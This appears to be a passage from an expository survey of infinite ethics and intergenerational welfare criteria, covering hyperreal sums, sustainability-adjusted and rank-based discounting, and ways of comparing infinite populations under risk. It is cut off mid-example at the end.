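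Raising one period's value by c raises every running total from then on by c, so it raises the stream's value by c. Swapping finitely many values leaves the running totals unchanged from some date onwards, so the stream's value stays the same. Hyperreal sums therefore satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, which Basu and Mitra showed no real-valued function can do.

We have to choose which sets of positions count as large. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions must be large, so that early entries don't matter. But this rule alone doesn't settle the value of the list 1, 0, 1, 0, ... Subtracting it from 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and multiplying the two lists gives 0 at every position. To keep the ordinary rule that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, we have to decide whether the odd or the even positions are large, which makes the first list equal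 to 1 or 0 respectively.

A free ultrafilter is a complete and consistent set of such decisions. For every set of positions, either that set or the set of remaining positions is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. These rules make the ordinary laws of arithmetic and order hold for hyperreal numbers too.

### What happens when ultrafilters disagree

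Different free ultrafilters can give the same stream different values. For the turn-taking pair, the difference between the running totals is 1, 0, 1, 0, ... If the set of odd positions is large under the chosen ultrafilter, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better by exactly 1. If the set of even positions is large, the two streams are equally good.

Other sums depend much more on the choice. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The sum is ω/2 + ½ if the odd positions count as large and −ω/2 if the even positions do. It is infinite either way, but the choice determines whether it is positive or negative.

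One response is to leave such sums undefined. Another is to adopt a particular ultrafilter, which ranks every pair of streams, but nobody can fully specify a free ultrafilter, and the choice would be arbitrary. Ord instead accepts a claim as true if it holds for every ultrafilter, rejects it if it holds for none, and otherwise treats it as indeterminate. Many useful claims hold for every ultrafilter. For instance, adding 7 to one term of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... always raises the sum by 7.

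This middle course ranks streams exactly as overtaking does, because one stream is better than another under every ultrafilter exactly when it overtakes the other. If its running total is larger at every time after some date, there are only finitely many exceptions, so the remaining dates form a large set under every ultrafilter. If its running total fails to be larger at infinitely many dates, those dates form a large set under some ultrafilter, and under that ultrafilter the stream is not better. By the same reasoning, one stream is at least as good as another under every ultrafilter exactly when it catches up.

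| Pair of streams | Overtaking | Catching up | Discount limit | Long-run average | Hyperreal sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | First | First | First, by an infinite amount | First, by 1 | First, by ω |
| (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...) | First | First | First, by 1 | Equal | First, by 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | Unranked | First | First, by ½ | Equal | First by 1, or equal |
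| Longer and longer turns | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | No average | Either may be better |

Given the theorems on strong Pareto and finite anonymity, any ranking here must be either incomplete or arbitrary. Ord suggests removing some of the indeterminacy by averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, the set of odd positions counts as large in half of them. The turn-taking streams would then differ by the average of 1 and 0, which is ½, and 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... would be worth the average of ω/2 + ½ and −ω/2, which is ¼. Both results match the discount limit. For the second sum, the discounted value is 1/(1+γ)², which approaches ¼ as γ approaches 1. But Ord has not found a satisfactory way to define the average.

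### What the numbers add

Ord accepts that overtaking is probably simpler than hyperreal sums, which rely on ultrafilters, for someone who wants only to rank streams. Even if the sums only reproduce the overtaking ranking, their numerical values help in working out how much better one stream is than another, or in using a stream's value in a further calculation.

Ratios and differences work as they do for finite sums. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth twice as much as (1, 1, 1, ...), and (0, 1, 1, ...) is worth 1 less than (1, 1, 1, ...). Dividing a stream's total by ω gives an average that still reflects changes in single periods. For (0, 1, 1, ...), the average is 1 − 1/ω, which is less than 1 but infinitely close to it.

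There are also infinite values much smaller than ω. A stream with value 1 only in periods whose numbers are squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) has a running total of about √T at date T, and its sum is √ω rounded down. Its ordinary sum is plus infinity, like that of (1, 1, 1, ...), and its ordinary average is zero, like that of an empty future.

Hyperreal numbers also make expected values more informative. Ordinary sums give a guaranteed endless future and a one-in-a-million chance of it the same infinite expected value. With hyperreal values, the guaranteed future is worth ω and the gamble is worth ω/1,000,000, so the guaranteed future is a million times better. In a case this simple, the overtaking criterion gives the same order when applied to the streams of expected values, (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0.000001, 0.000001, ...), but it doesn't give the ratio.

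### What a delay costs

Placing a zero in front of (1, 2, 3, ...) delays every value by one period and gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). Subtracting 1 from every period of the original gives the same stream. The delayed stream is therefore worse under any version of Pareto, even the weak one, although it still contains every value in the original.

At date T, the original stream's lead over the delayed one is just the original's value in period T, because the delayed stream has by then supplied everything else that the original has. This explains how all these methods treat delay.

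| Stream | Lead over its delayed copy at date T | Cost of delay in the discount limit | Cost of delay in hyperreal sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) | 1/2ᵀ | 0 | Infinitely small |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 1 if T is odd, 0 if even | ½ | 1 or 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3, ...) | T | Infinite | ω |

These losses from delay are not pure time preference as Koopmans defined it, because swapping the values of any two periods still makes no difference. But they can be enormous. If the future will be (1, 2, 3, ...), an evaluator who uses hyperreal sums should accept any finite sacrifice to prevent a one-period delay. Delaying the exponentially growing stream (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) by one period halves its value.

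Whether that is reasonable depends on how the delay affects people. Suppose each value in (1, 2, 3, ...) is the welfare of one generation. Subtracting 1 from every period makes every generation worse off, while having every generation born one period later with the same welfare makes nobody worse off. Both changes produce the same stream, (0, 1, 2, ...), because a stream lists only the value at each date and not who is alive then. A theory that satisfies Pareto therefore has to treat both as losses, and Ord accepts the loss from delay for this reason.

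If the future had a fixed last date, a delay would push the final period past that date, and its value would be lost. In an endless future, a delay doesn't push any period out. Comparing running totals still registers a loss because it treats an endless future like a series of futures with ever later fixed endings, and only in those finite futures does a delay remove any value.

Long gaps between periods of experience make the problem more serious. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy might live for ever, with infinitely many years of conscious experience, by alternating active periods of fixed length with hibernations that grow exponentially longer. If we count only active years, its stream could be (1, 1, 1, ...), which is worth ω. If we count calendar years, the active periods become so sparse that Ord puts the value at only about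 log ω, an infinitely small fraction of ω. The inhabitants would have the same experiences in the same order either way. An evaluator who uses hyperreal sums must therefore decide whether value belongs to dates or to moments of experience before adding anything up.

Ord considers fixing sums that begin late by letting a sum that starts at time a run to ω + a instead of ω. Every sum would then cover the same length of time, and shifting a stream would not change its value. But the value of the whole future would no longer equal the value up to time a plus the value afterwards, which he regards as a serious drawback.

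### Ord's list of open problems

The first limitation Ord himself lists is dependence on the ultrafilter. The others concern the choice of ω and what the method can add up.

He has no principled reason for measuring the infinite by ω rather than by some other infinite hyperreal, such as 2ω. He could reply that any unit will do, much as any platinum rod could have served as the metre. He could also move to the surreal numbers, a larger system in which ω has a more special place. For quantities that become infinite at a single moment, he stops the sum at a distance of 1/ω from that moment. This choice also lacks a full justification, but it doesn't affect streams whose values are all finite.

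The stopping point raises a further problem, which Ord calls spillover. A sum that runs to ω covers every finite date, but so does a sum that runs to ω/2, so the sum to ω seems to include contributions from infinite "dates" that are not part of the future. Every infinite stopping point has this problem because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal, and Ord offers no solution.

When value accumulates continuously, the method checks the running total only at whole-number times. Suppose the total rises to 1 in the first three months of each year, falls to −1 by the end of September and returns to 0 at the year's end. The total is always 0 if checked at the end of each year, but always 1 if checked at the end of each March. Ord's options are to exclude such cases, find a number system without this problem or accept that the result depends on when the total is checked.

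A harder problem arises when single periods have infinite value. A stream worth ω in every period, (ω, ω, ω, ...), would seem to be worth ω × ω, or ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, 7, ...), whose running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, is also worth ω², even though it is worse in every period. Ord thinks it might help to avoid totalling each period separately, though he has not worked this out. If each period's infinite value is spread over infinitely many places, we could total the value in a finite region of space and time and expand that region in all directions at once.

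Critics could also call the method a disguised comparison of growth rates, since everything that holds for all ultrafilters follows from how the running totals behave in the long run. Ord largely agrees, but replies that much the same is true of π. We could describe the area of a circle using only polygons with more and more sides, but mathematics would be much more awkward without a number for the limit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the sum of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... can depend on which ultrafilter is used, while π has the same value for everyone who calculates it.

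On any of Ord's versions, even a tiny chance of an infinitely valuable future outweighs every finite benefit. He replies that very large finite values cause similar trouble, and that the remedy is probably to limit what morality can demand of us rather than to change the values.

He also leaves aside the paradoxes that arise when there are infinitely many options. Pivato found one in a model of an exponentially growing economy, where some parameter values led to what he calls a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral". An undiscounted ranking can lead to endless postponement even in a simple case. Suppose a community has a store of grain that grows by 5% a year until they eat it, and that the benefit of eating it is proportional to its size. With γ = 0.95, waiting a year multiplies the discounted benefit by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so they should eat it now. Without discounting, overtaking, catching up,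 the discount limit and hyperreal sums all rank each later date above every earlier one, but rank never eating the grain below every other plan.

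## Criteria that discount but still protect later generations

Economists have proposed several criteria that keep the finite total of a discounted sum but change whose welfare loses weight.

We multiply every discounted sum by 1−γ, as Hutter does, so that the value of a constant stream equals its utility in each period. This makes the criteria easy to compare.

### Adding a term for the limit

Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996) begins with two ways a ranking can neglect people. A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it places one stream above another, there is a date after which no change to the values in either stream would alter the result. Discounted sums have this fault because the weights after a distant enough date are too small for later values to close the gap. A ranking is a dictatorship of the future if changes to finitely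 many periods can never alter the result, as is the case with long-run averages.

Her solution is to add a ranking of one kind to a ranking of the other:

W = (1−θ) × (1−γ)(u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + ...) + θ × (the limit of the stream)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the long run. The first term depends on every generation, and the second depends on the level at which the stream settles. For streams that never settle, the second term has to be something more general than a limit.

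One of her examples is an economy that cannot function without trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that felling the forest gives a value of 1 a year for 100 years and 0 afterwards, while preserving it gives 0.9 a year forever. With γ = 0.95, felling is worth 0.994 and preserving 0.9, so a discounting planner fells the forest. With θ = 0.2, felling is worth only 0.8 × 0.994 = 0.795, and preserving is still worth 0.9. A high enough γ would also make preserving this forest the better choice, but Chichilnisky shows that for any γ below 1 there is a similar case, with a longer delay before the collapse, in which felling has the higher discounted sum.

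### Why there is often no best plan

Imagine a fishery that yields 0.7 a year. If the owners close it for ten years, it will yield nothing during the closure and 1 a year forever afterwards. They can close it whenever they like. With γ = 0.95 and θ = ½, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Discounted part | Limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 0.599 | 1 | 0.799 |
| Close in 10 years | 0.639 | 1 | 0.820 |
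| Close in 50 years | 0.692 | 1 | 0.846 |
| Never close | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

The limit is 1 no matter when the closure happens, so the date affects only the discounted part. Postponing the closure by a year gains 0.7 now and loses 1 ten years later, which is discounted to 0.599. This comparison is the same every year, so each later closure is better than the one before, and the totals approach 0.85 without reaching it. As with the community that never ate its grain, postponing every year leads to the worst plan of all, which is never closing.

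The trap disappears if the discount rate falls towards zero. If each calendar year k has a fixed weight of 1/k², postponing the closure by a year from year k gains 0.7/k² and loses 1/(k+10)². The gain exceeds the loss only up to year 51, so the best plan is to close the fishery in year 52. Chichilnisky (2010) states in *Sustainable development* that, for a renewable resource in general, an optimal plan exists if and only if the discount rate approaches zero. That plan approaches what she calls the green golden rule, the highest level of utility that can last forever.

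She sees the falling discount rate as an advantage of the criterion. In the experiments she cites, people discounted by 15% a year or more over up to about five years and by about 2% a year over a century, though she calls this evidence tentative. However, each weight must stay fixed to its calendar year, because owners who restarted the weights at year 1 every year would always plan to close the fishery 51 years later.

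The limit term also has no effect when the resource cannot renew itself. If people live off a fixed stock of oil, their consumption must eventually fall towards zero under every plan. The limit is then zero for every plan, so the criterion gives the same ranking as discounting. Chichilnisky attributes this result to the economist Geoffrey Heal, and notes that it changes if people also benefit from the oil left in the ground.

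The limit term also does not protect any particular distant generation. A disaster lasting from year 1,000 to year 1,000,000 would leave the limit unchanged, and at γ = 0.95 those years together have a discounted weight of less than 10⁻²².

### When the present is better off than the future

Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, were troubled by the effect of discounting in an economy that needs both machinery and an exhaustible resource. People there can keep consumption constant forever by building up machinery as the resource runs down. But a planner who maximises a discounted sum lets consumption sink towards zero in the long run, even if the discount factor γ is very close to 1.

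Their alternative, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, compares the present generation's welfare u₀ with the value W′ of the whole stream after it:

- If u₀ is at most W′, then W = (1−γ)u₀ + γW′, as in ordinary discounting.
- If u₀ is greater than W′, then W = W′, and the present generation has no weight.

Later welfare is therefore discounted only when the future is better off than the present. To find the value of a stream that becomes constant, we work backwards. Take (3, 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, ...) with γ = 0.9:

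1. The constant part is worth 2.
2. The 4 before it is greater than 2, so it has no weight, and the value stays at 2.
3. The 1 is less than 2, so the value becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9.
4. The 3 is greater than 1.9, so the value stays at 1.9.

Raising the first value from 3 to 1,000 would change nothing. For other bounded streams, we repeat the same calculation from later and later starting dates and take the limit of the results.

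Asheim and Mitra's rule satisfies Hammond equity for the future. Suppose the present generation gives something up, every later generation gains the same amount, and the present generation still ends up better off than the later ones. Under this condition, the sacrifice cannot make the stream worse. Ordinary discounting violates the condition. At γ = 0.95, the stream (10, 1, 1, ...) is worth 1.45 and (5, 1.1, 1.1, ...) is worth about 1.30, so a discounting planner rejects the sacrifice. Under Asheim and Mitra's rule, the streams are worth 1 and 1.1.

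### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, point out that defending discounting as a protection against excessive sacrifice works only if later people are richer. They propose basing the weights directly on how well off people are.

Their criterion, rank-discounted utilitarianism, sorts the stream from worst off to best off and discounts by position in the sorted list:

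V = (1−β)(u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + ...)

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest value in the stream, u₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and β is a rank discount factor between 0 and 1. Moving a generation to another date does not change its rank, so the criterion satisfies even unrestricted anonymity. A low β expresses a strong aversion to inequality.

If a stream never falls, each generation's rank equals its date, so the formula is an ordinary discounted sum with γ = β. Asheim and Mitra's rule gives the same value for such streams, because the present is never better off than the future.

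Some endless streams cannot be sorted. We can sort (3, 1, 2, 5, 5, ...) into (1, 2, 3, 5, 5, ...), but we cannot sort (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), because the 1 would have to come after infinitely many zeros, and every position in the list has only finitely many positions before it. A stream can be sorted exactly when each value has only finitely many lower values after it.

For the remaining bounded streams, Zuber and Asheim use the level ℓ, the lowest level to which the stream keeps returning or coming arbitrarily close. They sort the values below ℓ and measure how far each falls short:

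V = ℓ + (1−β)[(u₍₁₎ − ℓ) + β(u₍₂₎ − ℓ) + ...]

Values above ℓ have no weight. In the stream (3, 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, ...), ℓ is 2 and only the 1 is below it. With β = 0.9, the stream is therefore worth 2 + 0.1 × (1 − 2) = 1.9.

The theorems on anonymity and Pareto do not rule out this criterion because it satisfies strong Pareto only for streams that can be sorted. This restriction is a serious drawback in some cases. For example, the criterion ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) no higher than (0, 0, 0, ...), although infinitely many generations are better off in the first stream.

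Ranking also makes the criterion time-inconsistent. Suppose the present generation has 25, everyone from the fourth generation on has 50, and we must choose between (5, 36) and (10, 30) for the second and third generations. The first option gives the poorer generation 5 less and the richer one 6 more. The loss of 5 ranks first and counts in full. With β = 0.9, the gain of 6 ranks third and counts as 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so we choose (10, 30). Once the present generation has gone, the gain ranks second and counts as 5.4, so our successors prefer (5, 36). They could avoid this reversal by keeping past generations in the ranking.

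### Maximin and leximin

As β approaches zero, the criterion becomes maximin, which evaluates a stream by its lowest level, or by the level its levels approach from above if there is no lowest. Economists associate maximin with John Rawls, though he did not propose this form of it for choices between generations. Chichilnisky rejects it because it ignores improvements for everyone except the worst off.

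Leximin repairs this by comparing the worst-off generations first, then breaking ties by comparing the second worst off, and so on. If two streams are identical after some date, only finitely many values need to be sorted. For example, leximin ranks (1, 3, 4, 5, 5, ...) above (1, 2, 9, 5, 5, ...) because 3 is greater than 2. It satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so no real-valued function can represent it. Hammond equity is a weaker principle in the same spirit. It says that if two streams differ in only two periods, and the same period is the poorer one in both, then the stream that is better for that period is at least as good. Dubey and Laguzzi cite a proof by Alcantud and Garcia-Sanz that no numerical function satisfies both Hammond equity and strong Pareto if there are four or more utility levels.

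The table compares the criteria, with γ and β at 0.9 and θ at ½.

| Stream | Discounted sum | Sum plus limit | Sustainable discounted | Rank-discounted | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 2, ...) | 1.71 | 1.855 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2, 2, ...) | 1.72 | 1.860 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 9, 9, 9, ...) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| (1, 9, 1, 9, ...) | 4.79 | No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

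The first two rows contain the same values in a different order, and only rank discounting and maximin treat them as equally good.

### Saving, growth and climate policy

Maximin and leximin forbid even a small sacrifice by a generation that would end up worst off. Both rank (100, 100, 100, ...) above (99, 200, 200, ...), so a society that followed either would never start to grow. Rank discounting permits this sacrifice if β exceeds 1/101, or about 0.01.

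In a standard growth model, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. An ordinary planner with γ = 0.95 adjusts saving until the return is 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%. If capital is scarce and earns 8%, she saves, and consumption rises towards a steady level. If capital is plentiful and earns only 3%, she runs it down and leaves later people poorer. Zuber and Asheim show that rank discounting and sustainable discounting both recommend her plan when capital is scarce, but hold consumption constant forever when it is plentiful. In the model with an exhaustible resource, both allow growth at first and then keep consumption level. A lower β stops growth sooner. At β = 0.9, it stops when the return falls to about 11%.

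Rank discounting also changes the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. The rate δ now comes from β and reflects aversion to inequality, so its sign depends on who is better off. With δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and growth of 2% a year, the rule gives the usual 5.5%. Suppose instead that climate change makes consumption fall by 1% a year for 50 years, after which it jumps above today's level and stays there. For year 50, the ordinary rule gives 1.5% − 2% = −0.5%. Because the people of year 50 are the worst off of all, rank discounting subtracts δ instead of adding it, which gives −1.5% − 2% = −3.5%. Zuber and Asheim conclude that a planner who dislikes inequality should favor Nordhaus's gradual climate policy if later people will be richer anyway, and should act more strongly than Stern proposed if they will be poorer.

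### A poor far future and a rich one

Suppose welfare is 3 a year for the next 10,000 years, and our choices affect only the level after that. We discount at 1% per year or per rank, and set θ to ½.

| Improvement after year 10,000 | Discounted sum | Sum plus limit | Sustainable and rank-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.5 | 1 |
| From 4 to 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ |

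Sustainable and rank discounting both make the welfare of distant generations decisive if those generations will be poorer than we are. If they will be richer, both criteria reproduce the discounted sum and give the far future almost no weight. Most longtermist arguments concern this richer future, in which enormous numbers of people flourish.

Chichilnisky's limit term gives weight to a rich future only if it never ends. Every scenario in Greaves and MacAskill's table has a last century, after which the value is zero, so the limit is zero however many people live before then. A longtermist could appeal to some probability of an endless future, but with θ = ½ and γ = 0.95, the limit term makes an endless future at today's level worth only as much as 20 present years. Raising its probability by one in a million would add about ten minutes of present welfare through that term. A larger population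 in the limit would raise the figure in proportion, but Chichilnisky sets population growth aside and assumes that each generation's utility is bounded.

Extinction causes a different problem for the other two criteria. If we count welfare in the empty periods after extinction as zero, ℓ is zero and every earlier generation with a good life is above it. If nobody's welfare is negative, every future that ends is then worth zero, whether it lasts a century or a billion years.

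We can avoid this by ranking people instead of periods, so that those who never exist have no rank. Asheim and Zuber extended rank discounting to populations of different sizes. Their version avoids the repugnant conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller population of excellent lives. Because the rank weights have a finite total, there is a limit to how much value extra people with low wellbeing can add.

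That limit applies to happy people too. Suppose 10 billion people are alive today, β is 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, and a life has positive value whenever its welfare is above zero. If 10²⁴ later people are all equally well off and better off than anyone alive now, they rank after us and together count for as much as 3.7 billion people at full weight. If they are all worse off than we are, they rank first, and our welfare counts for almost nothing.

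## Infinite populations and risky choices

The rankings discussed so far compare streams with one value for each date. If space is infinite, infinitely many people may be alive at every date, with no natural order for listing them. An agent also rarely knows which world her choice will bring about, so she has to compare probability distributions over infinite worlds as well as the worlds themselves.

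### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, all above some minimum size. He thinks our own world is probably like this, because a universe with infinitely many planets almost certainly has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. We can add or remove only a finite amount of good or bad, which leaves both infinite amounts unchanged. A theory that judges acts by the total value of the world therefore implies that it doesn't matter whether we end a famine or cause one, a problem Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

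Infinite populations also create a problem for theories other than total utilitarianism. A finite change in welfare doesn't alter the average across infinitely many people, just as it doesn't alter an infinite total. Many people who reject utilitarianism still think that we have some reason to increase total well-being, alongside our special obligations to particular people. They would lose that reason if nothing we did could change the total.

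Discounting by time doesn't solve the problem if space is infinite. If infinitely many people have good lives this year, this year's value is already infinite, whatever weight we give to later years. We would have to discount for distance in space as well, which almost nobody finds acceptable. Bostrom points out that even this would fail if the value in more distant regions grew faster than the weights shrank.

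We could instead evaluate only the effects of our acts. Bostrom objects that this would require us to do good even when, by the theory's own measure, doing so does not make the world better. He also objects that we can't be certain our effects are finite, so their expected value may still be infinite or undefined.

### Adding up the differences

Tarsney and Wilkinson answer the first objection with a principle on which a finite benefit does make an infinite world better. Their Sum of Differences principle compares two outcomes by subtracting the second outcome's value from the first's at each value location, then adding up the differences. The first outcome is better if the sum is positive, including plus infinity, and the two are equally good if it is zero. A location that doesn't exist in an outcome counts as having value 0 there.

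Suppose you can save either Ann or both Bob and Cy, in a world with infinitely many other people.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cy | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save Bob and Cy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so saving Bob and Cy is better.

Sum of Differences applies only if the sum is the same in every order. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* gives the example of a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add one +2 for every −1, the running total climbs to plus infinity. If we add one +2 for every three −1s, it falls to minus infinity. The principle therefore does not compare this world with an empty one.

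Almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds agrees with Sum of Differences where it applies. In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) notes that the principle follows from Pareto for locations, the rule that adding the same amounts to both worlds leaves their order unchanged, and agreement with ordinary totals when those are finite. If the differences in value between a first outcome and a second have a finite positive sum, a world containing only those differences is better than one with value 0 everywhere. Adding the second outcome's values to both of these worlds gives the original two outcomes in the same order, so the first is better. If the sum is infinite, we can shrink some of the first outcome's gains until the sum is finite and positive. The first outcome is still better with the smaller gains, and by Pareto, restoring them improves it further.

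### Adding up the differences in probability

The version for risky choices is the Sum of Value-Probability Differences. For each location and each value it might have, we multiply the value by the difference between its probabilities under the two options. We then add up the results. Again, the sum must not depend on the order in which we add them.

Suppose a fair coin decides what happens under each of two options:

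- Option P gives locations 1, 2, 3 and so on the values (2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) on heads and (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) on tails.
- Option Q gives (2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, ...) on tails and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) on heads.

| Location | Possible value | Chance under P | Chance under Q | Value × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Each later one | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

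The sum is 1, so P is better. The choice affects the later locations, which benefit on heads under P and on tails under Q, but it doesn't change each one's probability of benefiting, so they add nothing to the sum.

An agent can therefore ignore every location whose prospects do not depend on what she does. If only finitely many locations remain, the longtermist's calculation still works. For example, the earlier programme against extinction still has an expected benefit of a million lives even if distant galaxies contain infinitely many people, provided the programme does not change their prospects.

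### How our effects could be infinite

Current physics gives us some reason to think that we can affect only a finite amount of value. No influence travels faster than light, and life as we know it will end once the universe reaches heat death, when no usable energy is left. But several hypotheses would allow infinite effects:

- New universes: in Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, events in one universe affect others. Our descendants might learn to create new universes.
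- Infinite computation: a future civilisation might find a way to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds.
- Random fluctuations: in some versions of the standard cosmological model, chance events after heat death keep producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever. Our choices may influence which ones.
- Similar agents: evidential decision theory evaluates an act partly by what it is evidence for. In an infinite universe, your choice is evidence about infinitely many distant people who face almost the same choice.

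Tarsney and Wilkinson consider the random fluctuations the most plausible way for us to have infinite causal effects. These effects are unpredictable. We have no evidence that one choice makes a particular brain more likely to appear than another choice does, so the fluctuations drop out of the sum.

New universes and infinite computation are harder to ignore. Making humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it slightly more likely that our descendants will use such technologies. Infinite effects therefore arise in the decisions that longtermists care about most, though probably not in everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast.

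Some infinite effects are easy to evaluate. Suppose a choice raises the probability that an infinite happy population will exist from 50% to 51%. If each location has value 1, it adds 0.01 to the sum, so the sum is infinite. But if a choice makes it more likely that everyone will have 2 instead of 1, the sum contains infinitely many gains and losses, so the principle gives no answer. Tarsney and Wilkinson repair this by measuring every value from a baseline of 1, which leaves only gains. They argue that in cases like these, infinite effects strengthen longtermism, because nearly all of them would occur in the far future.

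Three other kinds of case remain unranked even with a baseline. A dash marks a person who does not exist.

| What the choice affects | Values if the population exists | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mixed population exists | (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) | From 50% to 51% |
| Which people exist | (1, –, −1, –, ...) or (–, 1, –, −1, ...) | 50% under either option |
| Which values or institutions last | (2, 6, 2, 6, ...) instead of (3, 4, 3, 4, ...) | From 50% to 51% |

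In each case, infinitely many locations gain and infinitely many lose, so the sum depends on the order in which we add the gains and losses. In the last pair, half the locations gain 0.02 in expectation and the other half lose 0.01. We might want to call the options in the middle row equally good, but the natural general rule behind that judgement, unrestricted anonymity, conflicts with Pareto.

### Persons or places

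A ranking could settle more cases by taking account of where value occurs, but it would have to treat places and times, not persons, as the basic locations. With finitely many locations, a total utilitarian can satisfy both Pareto for persons and Pareto for places and times. In infinite worlds, these two principles can conflict.

James Cain published a classic case in 1995. In Carlsmith's version, infinitely many immortal people all start out happy. On day 1, person 1 becomes unhappy forever. On day 2, person 2 does, and so on.

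| Day | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In one hypothetical world, infinitely many people are happy every day and only finitely many are unhappy, but each person has finitely many happy days followed by an eternity of unhappy ones. If happiness and unhappiness are swapped, every day looks terrible, but each person has finitely many unhappy days followed by an eternity of happy ones. Carlsmith prefers the second world because he thinks people matter more fundamentally than times do.

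He also adapts a simpler case from Frank Arntzenius, in which people live in a single room one after another, forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person could have either 100 years at a wellbeing level of 10 or 1,000 years at a level of 9. The longer lives are better for every person, giving each 9,000 units of wellbeing instead of 1,000, but the shorter lives make wellbeing higher in every year in the room, which is the only place that exists.

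Choosing persons also has a drawback. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues that rankings based on Pareto for persons leave options unranked in many realistic cases, so he chooses places instead.

### Expanding regions

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed the best-known way of using places to compare infinite worlds. We start from any point, expand a region evenly in all directions, and compare how much value the region contains in each world. If one world's lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount, wherever we start, that world is better.

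This method extends the overtaking criterion to worlds with no first date. Suppose that Bostrom's immortal person has also always existed, and the choice is between (..., 3, 2, 3, 2, ...) and (..., 4, 0, 4, 0, ...). At any date, both lives already contain infinite well-being, so we can't compare running totals. But every stretch of four or more days contains more well-being in the first life, so the first life is better. The method also ranks (2, 6, 2, 6, ...) above (3, 4, 3, 4, ...) if the values occur at evenly spaced places.

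Arntzenius extended the method to risk by replacing the value at each place with its expected value. A coin toss between value 2 everywhere and value 0 everywhere then counts as a world with value 1 everywhere, so it is better than a guarantee of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

The main objection is that the results depend on how people are spread out. If we reduced by 0.1% the gaps in an endless row of happy planets that never interact, a stretch that used to contain a million planets would contain about 1,001,000. The number of extra planets keeps growing as the region expands, so their happiness eventually outweighs any finite amount of suffering. Carlsmith objects that, under this method, we should add any finite number of miserable worlds if doing so would move the planets closer together, although nobody on the planets would notice.

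The method also fails to rank some pairs of worlds. Compare a world with value 0 everywhere to a line of places with values (..., −1, −1, 100, 1, 1, ...). If we start at the 100, the total inside the region stays at 100. If we start 51 places to the left, the total eventually settles at −2, because by then the region contains 102 more −1s than 1s. The result depends on the starting point, so neither world is better by this method. The method also doesn't apply when we cannot match up the two worlds' spaces place by place.

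### How much an impartial ranking can compare

Someone who thinks position is irrelevant may want a ranking that ignores it but leaves fewer pairs of outcomes unranked than Sum of Differences does. Goodman and Lederman (2024) show in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that there is little room for such a ranking.

Permutation invariance says that rearranging people's values in the same way in two worlds leaves the order of the worlds unchanged. It does not say that a rearranged world is as good as the original, so it avoids the clash between unrestricted anonymity and Pareto. But no complete ranking can satisfy both permutation invariance and strong Pareto. We can see this from three worlds with the same people:

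- A is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
- B is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
- C is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

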